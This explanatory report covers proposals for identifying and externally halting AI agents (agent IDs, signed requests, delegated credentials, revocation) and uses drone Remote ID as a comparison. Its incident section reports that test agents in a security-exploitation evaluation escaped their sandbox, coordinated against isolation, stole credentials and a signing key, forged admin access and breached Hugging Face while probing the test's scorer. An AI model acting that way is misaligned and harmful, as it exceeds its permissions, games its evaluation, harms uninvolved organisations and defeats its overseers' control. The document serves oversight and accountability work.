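# Identifying and shutting down deployed AI agents: agent IDs, halt protocols and the lessons of drones, vehicles and emergency stops

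## Why identify AI agents or stop them from outside?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as web browsers, program code, online accounts or payment cards, with limited human involvement. It can send an email, pay a bill or delete a file, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Many of an agent's actions affect people and organisations that had no say in running it, and researchers and legislators have proposed two measures to protect them. One is an agent ID, an identifier attached to a running agent and linked to information about it and to someone responsible for it. The other is a third-party halt, a shutdown initiated by someone other than the organisation that runs the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical reason for wanting both: when a system causes an incident, an investigator may not know whom to investigate, and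 when it malfunctions, it may be unclear whom to contact to shut it down.

### The parties to an agent's action

Suppose a traveller asks a travel company's assistant to book a room in Lisbon for three nights, at under 150 euros a night. The company's software sends the request to a language model with a list of available tools: a browser, the traveller's calendar and her saved card. The model first outputs a search command as text. The software runs the search and returns the results to the model, which picks a hotel in its next output and then fills in the booking form. The software carries out each output and returns the result until the booking is confirmed, and the traveller may see nothing between her request and the confirmation.

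This booking involves six parties. The developer trained the model. The travel company is the operator (EU law says "deployer"), which runs the agent and is responsible for it. The host is the cloud provider on whose computers the agent runs, and the traveller is the user. The hotel's website is the counterparty, a role that a person or another agent could also fill. The state makes rules for all of them and can sometimes order them to act. One party can hold several of these roles. OpenAI and Google run agents on models they trained, and, as Chan and colleagues point out, people can run a system on their own or rented hardware, which makes the user the operator too. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer may not know that a given agent exists.

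Now suppose the agent has a fault and books the room forty times. The hotel sees forty orders from a web browser. It may not know that software placed them, which company runs that software, or which of the company's many running copies, called agent instances, is at fault. Chan and colleagues treat an instance as roughly one chat session. They want each instance to have an ID because two instances of the same system can behave quite differently if they have different instructions, or if one malfunctions or is hijacked by an attacker. The hotel can refuse the orders, but it can't shut down the agent, which may go on to try other hotels.

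### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a real company, Hugging Face, was in the hotel's position, with much more at stake. Its website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The test ran in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Agents running on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of what followed. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

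According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, agents reached the public internet on 8 July through a flaw in an internal software service. They found other people's login credentials exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they used some of these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to take control of parts of its production infrastructure. They were trying to pass the test. Many of its 898 tasks may have been impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents mentioned in messages to one another were among them.

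METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an outside account the same day. It had sent two staff members, along with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to keep them all isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI (2026), in its first public account on 21 July, had said the aim was to obtain the test's solutions. The counts are approximate. The investigators' data missed a small fraction of the activity, and to read much of some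 1,300 very long transcripts they relied on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their inquiry also ended at 13 July, so the account of how the two companies traced the attack rests on the companies' own statements.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring, closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When it published its *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026) on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know who was responsible. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it, or whether that was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. It reported the matter to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

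OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, a week after the intrusion's last day and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's own network had led its staff to the ExploitGym runs. They found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left in an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI thus identified its agents by matching traces they had left behind. It went public on 21 July, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the case was likely to raise questions about liability.

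Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions interrupt running systems, observes that Hugging Face, a private firm, stopped the intrusion with its own defences and without a dedicated AI regime. Perez adds that no such regime was behind the US export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models a month earlier. But Hugging Face could only remove the agents from its own machines and had no means of ending the runs at OpenAI that had produced them. Many of those runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish. Others continued, and OpenAI began shutting ExploitGym down only on 19 July, after agents had gained control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure.

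### Four questions

The incident raises four questions, and an answer to one of them need not answer the rest:

1. Which agent is this?
2. Who answers for it?
3. May it do this?
4. Who can stop it?

Identification means saying which agent is acting, and authentication means proving it. A guest who gives her name at a hotel desk identifies herself, and her passport authenticates the claim. The agent that founded the message board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and METR reports that a later agent with the same task chose a variant so that others could tell the two apart. Such names rely on good faith, as does the name a program gives when it contacts a website, which Chan and colleagues note any attacker could mimic. Inside OpenAI, many test agents logged in to the internal software service with one shared credential (any digital document or key that proves an identity or a permission),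 so a login proved that some test agent was there but not which one.

A digital signature gives firmer proof, using a pair of mathematically related cryptographic keys. The travel company, for example, keeps one key private and publishes the other. To sign a message, its software calculates a code from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then run a check that succeeds only if the matching private key produced that code for exactly that message. The company never sends its private key to anyone, whereas a password has to be sent to the checker, who could copy it. An eavesdropper could still record a signed message and resend it later. To prevent this, the checker can pick a random number and ask the company to sign it.

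A successful check shows that somebody used the key, but not who. A party that both sides trust therefore has to vouch that the key belongs to the travel company, much as a certificate confirms a website's address. Keys can also be stolen. OpenAI reports that on 13 July agents stole the signing key of one of its internal servers and used it to make an administrator credential, which the server accepted. The remedy is to revoke the credential, which means cancelling it before it expires, but this can begin only after somebody notices the theft.

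Knowing which model an agent runs on does not establish who is responsible for the agent. If Hugging Face had learned on 13 July that some of its intruders ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, it would still have had to find the operator, meaning whichever of the model's many users had started them. In this case the operator was also the developer, which made the search easier than it would often be.

Authorisation is permission to do a particular thing, and a system can identify someone correctly yet still let them do something they have no permission to do. A hotel guest's key card should open her room but not the safe. The Hugging Face credentials that the agents picked up were genuine and carried the right to write to the site, so the site accepted them, but neither their owners nor OpenAI had authorised what the agents did. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it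 lay outside their assigned tasks. Hugging Face met the same difficulty when its staff gave the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

The last question is who can stop the agent. For most of the period, OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not decide to. On 27 June, eleven days before the agents reached the internet in the run-up to the attack, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals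 could have triggered an earlier response.

Stopping the runs still took time after the decision. OpenAI began halting them on 19 July and had reports by 23 July that everything using that family of research models was shut down. On 29 July it shut down another version that its staff had found since then. It took this long even though OpenAI had trained the models, ran the agents and controlled the research environment, roles that three separate firms hold in the hotel booking.

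### An off switch that others can use

OpenAI has since built a better way to halt its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every workload that runs a model in the company's research infrastructure. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if the system itself goes down. This addresses the slow response in July, but it would have done little for Hugging Face, which could not have triggered the halt and did not know that OpenAI was the company that could.

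A switch is interoperable if it works across products and organisations because they share a message format and rules. Any counterparty could then use the same procedure to request a halt from any participating operator, as a phone on one network can call a phone on another. The parties would have to agree in advance on how a message names the agent, where to send it, what counts as having stopped, and how the operator confirms it. They would also have to authenticate the sender, or a rival or prankster could shut down the travel company's agents by spoofing (sending a false command that appears genuine). And they would need to know whether a message is a halt request or a halt order, which the operator is legally obliged to obey. Some of the kill-switch proposals now before legislators would let officials issue halt orders.

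Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji write in *AI Kill Switches* (November 2026) that a person who needs to halt an AI system must find out where the incident originates, what the least disruptive mechanism for ending it is, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them. Afterwards, that person must check whether it worked. Whoever controls the mechanism may be neither the system's developer nor its owner. According to the paper, if an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may take several broader switches and more coordination.

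An agent ID alone would probably not have helped much in July. The agents were using other people's accounts, and there is little reason to think they would have identified themselves honestly. A known address for halt requests looks more promising, since the name of an OpenAI server turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. It is not clear from either company's account whether the name turned up early enough to have saved days.

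### Three older regimes

Drones, road vehicles and industrial machinery pose an older version of the problem. They operate among strangers who may need to know whose machine it is or need it to stop, and who often have no dealings with its operator. Drone Remote ID makes a drone broadcast an identifier and its position by radio, but gives nobody on the ground a way to bring it down. An emergency stop, such as the red button beside an escalator, lets anyone halt the machine but doesn't identify its operator. Perez notes that it takes no special expertise to recognise the hazard and no permission to act. Vehicles have some of both, because a number plate leads to a registered keeper and a manufacturer or lender can disable some cars remotely.

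The comparison between AI agents and these machines is weakest on number and location. A drone, a car or an escalator is one object in one place. According to METR, the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Those that attacked Hugging Face worked through the computers and accounts of several other organisations.

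## What would an agent ID contain, and how would it be checked?

A regulator can use an aircraft's tail number to look up its maintenance and incident records. Chan and colleagues propose a similar ID for AI agents, made up of an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a string of characters unique to one instance, and the attributes are any facts about that instance that could help those who deal with it. The ID can hold an attribute directly, such as the operator's name, or link to information stored elsewhere, such as a database of past incidents.

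Existing labels are too coarse to identify one copy of an agent. An API token, the code that a program presents to use another company's service, usually identifies a user or a device, and other services don't recognize it. A user account covers everything its owner runs, and a system card, the document in which a developer describes a system and its test results, covers every copy of that system. If the travel company's agent books forty rooms by mistake, a hotel that can identify only the product must either tolerate the error or turn away all of the company's customers. With an instance identifier, the hotel could refuse only the faulty copy.

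### What the ID would hold, and for whom

Chan and colleagues sketch a simple format consisting of a system identifier followed by an instance identifier. All copies of the travel assistant would share the system identifier, which would change if the company switched to another model. Each customer's session would have its own instance identifier.

The attributes could describe the instance's history (earlier incidents), properties (evaluation results), context (its instructions and stored memory) or relationships to other agents (which instance created it and which it has created). They can also vary in scope. An incident record might cover a single instance, all of one user's instances, or every version of GPT-4. For a basic system, Chan and colleagues suggest only a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants.

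The operator would usually issue the ID, since its software can generate one whenever a customer opens a new session. Other parties could add to it. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, an auditor reads an agent's whole interaction history to check for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the agent reads), then attaches a certificate to the ID. They acknowledge that this is a privacy problem, because the auditor would see everything the user had told the agent. People who run agents on their own computers would need another issuer, because websites that demanded IDs could otherwise shut them out. Chan and colleagues suggest Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates automatically, as a possible model, but leave the details to later work.

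A counterparty would receive the ID along with the agent's request. Regulators and auditors might get it later, from the counterparty or from stored records. Each party could see different parts of the ID. For example, it could include the user's verified name but show it only to government authorities, while the hotel would see the rest. This protects the user only if those who see the name keep it private, and Chan and colleagues doubt that an issuer could stop them from passing it on.

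*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and other co-authors, distinguishes the ID from two things it might carry, identity binding and certification. Identity binding authenticates a person or company and links that identity to an agent or its actions. Certification gives assurance about an agent's behaviour or properties. Binding matters because an AI agent is not a legal entity, so a hotel with a claim for forty unpaid rooms needs a person or company to bring it against. The paper stresses that the link need not be public. For example, an issuer could hold the traveller's name and release it only if a court asked.

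The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's 2024 article in The Atlantic, *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, makes the simpler proposal of labelling agents as agents and limiting how long they can run. Chan and colleagues credit Zittrain with the idea for their scenario of a neglected agent that starts to spam discussion forums. Each forum has the agent's ID, blocks the agent and notifies its operator. After receiving several complaints about the same ID, the operator investigates and may shut the agent down. If the label contained only the word "agent", the forums would know they were dealing with a machine but not which operator to notify.

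Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials of agent IDs, in settings where an agent can do a lot of damage, such as when it makes large payments or contacts real people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a lower rate.

A counterparty also needs reason to trust an ID. Someone could alter it in transit, forge one in an operator's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. The encrypted connections that websites already use prevent alteration, and digital signatures expose forgeries. To guard against misattached IDs, the paper suggests cryptographically tying the ID to each of the agent's outputs, much as the C2PA standard ties a statement of origin to a photograph. Even an authentic ID may be inaccurate, because the operator may have made a mistake or failed to update it. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without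 updating the model's system card.

### Five designs

Engineers can use several methods to give an agent an identity, and they prove different things. The table compares them from the point of view of the hotel that receives a booking.

| Design | What the hotel learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared name | What the sender calls itself | Whether that is true |
| Signed web request | That the sender has a key belonging to a particular web address | Who is behind the address, and what the user allowed |
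| Delegated credential | That a user gave this agent certain permissions | Whether this booking is what the user wanted |
| Registry entry | What the registrar checked when it made the entry | Whether the sender is the agent in the entry, unless it also signs |
| Pairwise pseudonym | That this is the same party as last time | Who that is, and how it behaved elsewhere |

Most automated visitors to websites now identify themselves with the User-Agent, a line of text sent with each request. Anyone can copy it. An agent that works through the Chromium browser may also need to give Chromium's name so that pages display properly, which leaves no room for its own. Websites therefore often check the sender's IP address as well, but a cloud company may own that address and rent it to successive customers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, list these weaknesses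 as the reason for a signed alternative, commonly known as Web Bot Auth. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

In Web Bot Auth, an agent's identifier is the web address where it publishes its public keys. The agent signs its requests, and a website can fetch the keys to check the signatures, even if it has never dealt with the agent before and shares no password with it. The website can then count, limit or block requests by that address, as it does now with names and IP addresses, which are easier to fake.

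A signed request links the agent to a web address but not to a user. Delegated credentials add the link to a user. The user logs in to a service and approves what the agent may do, and the service issues the agent a token with those permissions. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many of the screens where people let an app see their calendar, works this way. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute NIST, says that many people instead give an agent their own password, and that the website may then be unable to tell the agent from the person. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them.

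Delegation is weaker when it relies on a bearer token, which works for anyone who gets hold of it, like a cinema ticket. An extension to OAuth called DPoP makes the holder prove possession of a private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows finer permissions, so the traveller could approve one booking in Lisbon for up to 450 euros rather than unlimited use of her card. Payment companies are working on records of such approvals. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, introduced with Google in March 2026, is meant to be a tamper-proof log of the agent actions a user has authorised.

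A registry adds a place to look up agents. It could be central, with one body keeping all the entries, or federated, with many bodies keeping their own lists and recognising one another's. A registrar that demanded company documents could tell the hotel which legal entity runs the agent, which a web address alone does not show. It would also become a gatekeeper, and an outage or a wrongful deletion there could affect every agent on its list. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, would have each operator publish its own card stating the agent's identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys. The draft's one central registry would list the fields a card may contain, not the agents themselves, so that everyone reads the cards the same way.

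With pairwise pseudonyms, by contrast, the issuer gives each counterparty a different identifier for the same user or agent, so a hotel and an airline cannot combine their records to follow one traveller. OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, already offers this for people. But the forums in the spam scenario would each complain about a different identifier. The operator could still connect the complaints if it had issued all of the pseudonyms, but the forums could not warn one another. That seems an acceptable trade-off for hotel bookings, but counterparties may well want a stable identifier for agents that move large sums. The chapter on use and evasion discusses the privacy objections to stable identifiers.

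### Checking a booking request

Suppose the travel company publishes its keys at travel.example, and its assistant tries to book the room in Lisbon at 14:00. A careful exchange under Web Bot Auth would run as follows.

1. The assistant's software writes the booking request and signs it. The signature covers the hotel's web address, the address travel.example, a creation time of 14:00, an expiry time of 14:05 and a digest of the booking details. A digest is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. The request also states which of the company's keys made the signature.
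2. The hotel's server sees the address travel.example and looks for that site's keys in its own memory. If it has none, it fetches them over an encrypted connection from a fixed location on travel.example that the draft reserves for this purpose.
3. The server takes the key that the request names and checks the signature and the digest. If anyone has changed the dates or the price, or signed with some other key, the check fails.
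4. The server compares the times with its clock. At 14:02 the request passes, and at 14:06 it is too late.
5. The server decides whether the agent may do this. Web Bot Auth has no rules for this step. The hotel might allow travel.example ten bookings a day, and it might ask for a delegated credential showing that the traveller approved up to 450 euros.
6. If everything is in order, the hotel makes the booking. Otherwise it refuses, and can send back a standard error code, including one that asks an agent without a signature to supply it.

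In step 2, the server must store each key together with the address it came from. If it stored only the keys, a fraudster could publish a key at their own address, let the server fetch it once, and then sign a request that gives travel.example as its source. The server would find the key in memory, confirm the signature and attribute the request to the travel company. The company could not prevent this, because the server would not have checked the company's list of keys.

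The draft's minimum requirements are looser than this example. A signature need only cover the hotel's web address and the location of the agent's keys, so it remains valid for any page and any content on the hotel's site until it expires. Anyone who saw the request could reuse the signature for a different booking. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, but that is a long time for a booking signature to remain reusable. They do not require the digest because most automated traffic only reads pages, and software must hold each outgoing message in memory to compute one. A hotel that takes bookings could require a digest. It could also prevent reuse by having the agent sign a random number.

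If the check succeeds, the hotel knows that someone with a key from travel.example signed this request, and that whoever controls travel.example vouches for the key. Meunier and Major say this does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether the request is authorised. They designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. An operator with a bad record can drop its address and start again under a new one.

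The signature also doesn't depend on the model. The travel company could replace its model overnight and its requests would look the same. If a malicious web page hijacked the assistant, the assistant's software would sign its requests with the same genuine key. All forty mistaken bookings would pass steps 1 to 4. Signatures would still help the hotel, because it could see that the bookings came from travel.example, stop accepting them after the second, and look up whom to contact.

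A stronger scheme would tie the credential to the agent's software. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity bound to signatures of its code and model. Systems would check this identity at every critical operation. This would give outsiders some evidence of which model was running, if they trusted whoever measured the software. They still would not know whether the model was behaving safely, since the same model can act well in one session and badly in the next.

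### Copies, branches and sub-agents

Unlike an aircraft, an agent can split in two. Chan and colleagues define an agent instance by its context window (the text the model is currently working from) and the user who started it, and they work out what should happen to the ID when either changes.

If the traveller closes a session and reopens it the next day, the instance should keep its ID, because its history may explain what it does next. If she asks for a new answer halfway through and then continues from both answers, she has two branches that no longer affect each other, and each should get a new ID linked to their common ancestor. A composite of several agents needs its own ID with links to its parts, which may keep working separately. A fine-tuned model, which has been trained further on new data, may behave differently from the original, so it should get a new system identifier linked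 to the original's.

The links are most useful when one agent starts others. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who sets up an agent to make scam calls. The agent creates sub-agents, possibly with several operators, and each one phones victims through a telephone company that records the sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and then to the user. Chan and colleagues say the IDs would mainly save time, since investigators might also find the user by tracing internet addresses. A scammer could also choose operators that don't issue IDs, unless the telephone company required them.

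Operators can only record the changes they see. A user who pastes an old session into a new one creates a copy with no recorded link to the original. A program on someone's own computer could send the same question to agents at two companies and merge their answers, and neither company would know that the agents were being combined. An operator could look for such cases by comparing its users' sessions, but Chan and colleagues think such monitoring may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

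If an agent's private key sits in a file that the agent can read, anyone who copies the agent can copy the key too, and no website could tell the copy from the original. OpenAI's test agents had a version of this problem because many of them logged in with one shared credential. SPIFFE, an existing framework for giving cryptographic identities to running programs, offers a way around it. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks a program as it runs and then supplies its identity, so a new copy can get its own credential. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), names SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to identify agents.

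Sub-agents should also get less authority than their parent. The traveller's assistant might keep the right to spend 450 euros and give a sub-agent only the right to search. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to pass the original permission along a chain of people and agents while narrowing it at each step. Web Bot Auth can't do this. It lets a second party add its signature on top of the first, which is evidence that both were involved in the request, but Meunier and Major warn against treating the two signatures as delegation or consent.

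### Expiry and revocation

The main argument for short expiry is that a thief can use a one-hour credential for at most an hour, even if nobody notices the theft. NIST observes that companies often run agents briefly but give them keys that last much longer, and leave those keys in configuration files and logs. A drawback of short-lived credentials is that the issuer must keep renewing them, and if it goes offline, every agent that depends on it can be left without a valid credential.

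Revocation can work faster, but everyone who might accept the credential has to find out that it was cancelled. An issuer can publish a list of cancelled credentials, but the list will omit any cancelled since its last update. The issuer can also answer a query each time an agent presents a credential, which is quicker but lets the issuer see where the agent uses it.

Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its published list, but each website can keep accepting it until it next refreshes its copy of the list. In Meunier and Major's sample list, a key is valid for thirty days and websites may keep their copy for one day. A hotel that refreshed its copy just before the travel company removed a stolen key could go on accepting the thief's bookings for almost another day. Meunier and Major say the only faster remedy is to make signatures expire quickly.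 This stops someone who has copied an old signed request, but a thief with the private key can sign new ones. For payments or access to critical systems, a day is probably too long, and a website would need either a much shorter refresh time or a direct warning from the operator, which the draft provides no channel for.

Cancelling a credential does not stop the agent. The travel assistant could still visit any site that didn't ask for its key. Zittrain's limit on an agent's lifetime addresses this, because it applies to the program itself. The internet has long had such a limit for packets, the small units in which it carries data. Each router that forwards a packet lowers its counter by one and discards it if the counter reaches zero, so lost packets don't circulate for ever. A limit on an agent might count hours or actions. The operator's software or the host would have to enforce it,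 since a faulty agent might not stop itself. Such a limit would suit an agent that books a hotel better than one that a company wants to run all year, and a harmful agent could still do a lot of damage before reaching it.

### Finished standards and drafts

The schemes specific to agents were still drafts, projects or companies' own specifications in autumn 2026, but they build on finished standards such as OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. The signing method that Web Bot Auth uses is also a finished standard, published as RFC 9421 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

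An IETF document can look official well before it becomes a standard. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF's page for an early version of Web Bot Auth, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026), states that the draft had no endorsement or formal standing. A working group may then adopt a draft, agreeing to develop it, but the draft becomes a standard only after further review and publication as an RFC. The first working-group version of Web Bot Auth appeared on 1 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

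The group is behind schedule. Its charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, set April 2026 as the date for sending the specification to the IETF's steering group. The specification's scope includes AI agents that visit websites on behalf of users, but only websites intended for people. The travel assistant would be covered when it books through the hotel's web page, but not when it uses the hotel's programming interface or talks to an agent that the hotel runs. The group has also ruled out identifying the end user and tracking the reputation of particular bots.

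Other IETF drafts address related problems, including the agent card, which is an individual draft. In February, Pauly (2026) asked the group responsible for HTTP, the web's basic protocol, whether it wanted to adopt another draft. That draft offers four ways to supply the key for a signed request, ranging from a pseudonymous key inside the request to a token that shows delegation. A working group on the identity of programs in cloud systems has its own method of signing requests, and Sheffer (2026) sent out a revised version in April. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less duplication among such efforts than one might expect. For instance, another IETF group is writing a format in which publishers can state how AI systems may use their content, and it leaves the authentication of visitors to Web Bot Auth.

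The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has a community group on AI identity. It published a white paper in October 2025. In a March 2026 reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between the fine-grained control that people and agents expect and what existing identity systems can deliver. These papers are advice and analysis, not standards. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on replacing passwords, is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user. NIST says that work is in its early phases.

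NIST's project is still at the consultation stage. In its February concept paper, NIST asked basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity must include and whether that identity should last beyond a single task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the programme note for a conference session. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now includes a summary of those comments, and NIST was still inviting more in November. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". On 27 October, NIST followed its August post with Booth and co-authors' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). It plans to produce a practice guide with a worked example built from commercial products.

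In September, NIST (2026) finalised related guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidelines apply to tokens in general, whether a person or an agent holds them.

The agent project will begin with companies that manage their own agents, where one organisation can control both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, though they may include public-facing agents later. The hotel and Hugging Face both had to deal with untrusted outside agents.

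## What has drone Remote ID achieved?

Like the hotel with forty bookings, people who see a drone hovering over a school playground can't tell whose it is. The United States has had a rule intended to help them since 2021. Remote ID, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a digital licence plate, requires most drones to broadcast an identifier and their position in flight. It is probably the closest existing parallel to a compulsory agent ID, because the signal is electronic and the people who receive it need no prior dealings with the operator.

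### What a drone broadcasts

The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), codified in Part 89 of the US aviation regulations, requires a drone with built-in Remote ID to broadcast at least once a second from take-off to shutdown. The broadcast gives an identifier, the time, and the drone's position, altitude, velocity and emergency status. It also gives the position and altitude of the control station, where the pilot is. Reported positions must be within 100 feet of the true ones 95% of the time and be broadcast within a second of measurement.

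Anyone in range can receive Remote ID broadcasts, often with just a phone and a suitable app. The rule requires an open format and radio frequencies that personal devices can receive, which in practice means Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. An industry standard, ASTM F3411, defines the messages, and a companion standard, ASTM F3586, describes how manufacturers can build equipment that satisfies Part 89.

The eCFR's *Subpart B—Operating Requirement*, the current official text, gives pilots three ways to comply with Remote ID. They can fly a drone with Remote ID built in, attach a broadcast module (a small separate transmitter) to an older or home-made drone, or fly without any broadcast inside an FAA-recognized identification area, such as a model-aircraft club's field. Only schools, colleges and recognised community organisations can apply for an identification area. Pilots who use a module or an identification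 area must keep the drone in sight. Recreational drones of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less are exempt because their owners don't have to register them.

A drone with built-in Remote ID must test its transmitter before each flight and be unable to take off if the test fails. A module only has to warn the pilot of a failure. If the broadcast stops in mid-air, the pilot must land as soon as practicable.

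The broadcast identifies a drone by its serial number or by a session ID, a temporary substitute that was not yet available in 2024. It doesn't include the owner's name, and the FAA keeps its register of owners private, so a bystander can read the serial number but can't look up the owner. To reach the pilot, a police officer can walk to the control station's broadcast position or ask the FAA who registered the serial number. Walking over works only while the drone is flying. It works less well if the drone uses a broadcast module, because modules transmit the take-off point instead of the pilot's position (eCFR, *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules*), and the pilot may have moved. A register search works even after the drone has landed, but only if somebody registered it.

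The European Union and the United Kingdom have similar rules, which they call direct remote identification. Drones covered by these rules broadcast their serial number and a number that the authorities issued to the operator, so a receiver can recognise one operator across several drones. The EU has applied its rule since January 2024 to most drones with a European class label and to riskier flights that need an authorisation. EU rules also provide for internet-based identification in designated areas called U-space. The UK began applying its rule to most drones with a UK class label in January 2026, and plans to include most older drones with cameras in January 2028.

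### Why the broadcast stays local

The FAA's original proposal, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Federal Register, 2019), would have required drones to send their data over the internet to a company called a Remote ID service supplier, in addition to broadcasting it locally. People far away could then have followed a drone, and a supplier could have kept a record of its flights. The final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (Federal Register, 2021), eliminated the internet requirement.

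The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Drones* (2024) that the FAA acknowledged it had not anticipated many of the difficulties of the internet requirement. One obvious difficulty is that a drone in a valley without mobile coverage can't report to anyone, and the 2019 proposal needed special provisions for drones that lost their connection in flight. Somebody would also have had to pay for each drone's data connection and for the suppliers.

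Local broadcast avoids these costs, works without a network, and doesn't create a central government record of who flew where. But the signal can only be received within range, so police who want to monitor drones at a stadium need a receiver there. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told GAO they did not know whether enough sensors would be available.

Delivery companies and others who want to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight told GAO that a broadcast signal can't supply the live, networked data that traffic management needs. The FAA had expected industry to build internet-based identification voluntarily, but a group representing commercial operators reported little willingness to do so, citing practical problems such as signal interference. In May 2026 the FAA told GAO that a forthcoming rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight would provide a way forward. *Part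 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 10 July.

### Late deadlines and patchy compliance

Part 89 gave manufacturers until 16 September 2022 to build Remote ID into new drones, and pilots until 16 September 2023 to use it. The FAA relaxed both deadlines. It gave itself discretion to overlook manufacturers' violations until 16 December 2022. A day before the pilots' deadline, it acknowledged that compliance might be "difficult or impossible" for many of them. Broadcast modules were hard to find, so owners of older drones often had no legal way to fly outside an identification area. The FAA (2024) ended its leniency towards pilots on 16 March 2024, more than three years after it published the rule. Pilots who did not comply after that risked fines and the loss of their certificates.

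Nobody appears to have published a reliable national compliance rate. Rupprecht Law searched the US aircraft registry for four makes, DJI, Talos, EA Vision and XAG, and found that 4,612 aircraft, or 61.83% of the total, appeared not to comply. Very few of the aircraft without built-in Remote ID seemed to have an add-on module. The firm has an interest in the matter, since its lawyer argued the court case against the rule. Its percentage implies a sample of about 7,500 aircraft, whereas the FAA's estimates for the end of 2022 total about 2.4 million drones, and three of the four makes are known mainly for agricultural drones. The registry also records the equipment that owners declared, which may not match what their drones broadcast.

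Radio measurements have the opposite weakness, because a receiver can check only the drones that broadcast. SkySafe, a company that sells drone detection, collected signals from its nationwide sensor network over 30 days and found that 43% of the Parrot drones broadcasting Remote ID sent identifiers in a non-compliant format, inherited from an older French standard. Their owners may not have known, because a drone that broadcasts Remote ID can fail to comply even if the pilot has changed no settings.

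A better estimate may come from ASSURE, an alliance of universities that does research for the FAA. According to ASSURE's final report, its earlier traffic study (covered by DroneLife, 2025) led the researchers to recommend making Remote ID more effective. A follow-up project began in November 2024. ASSURE says the project examines compliance, traffic and collision risk by combining detection data with registrations and surveys, which should correct for some of the gaps in each.

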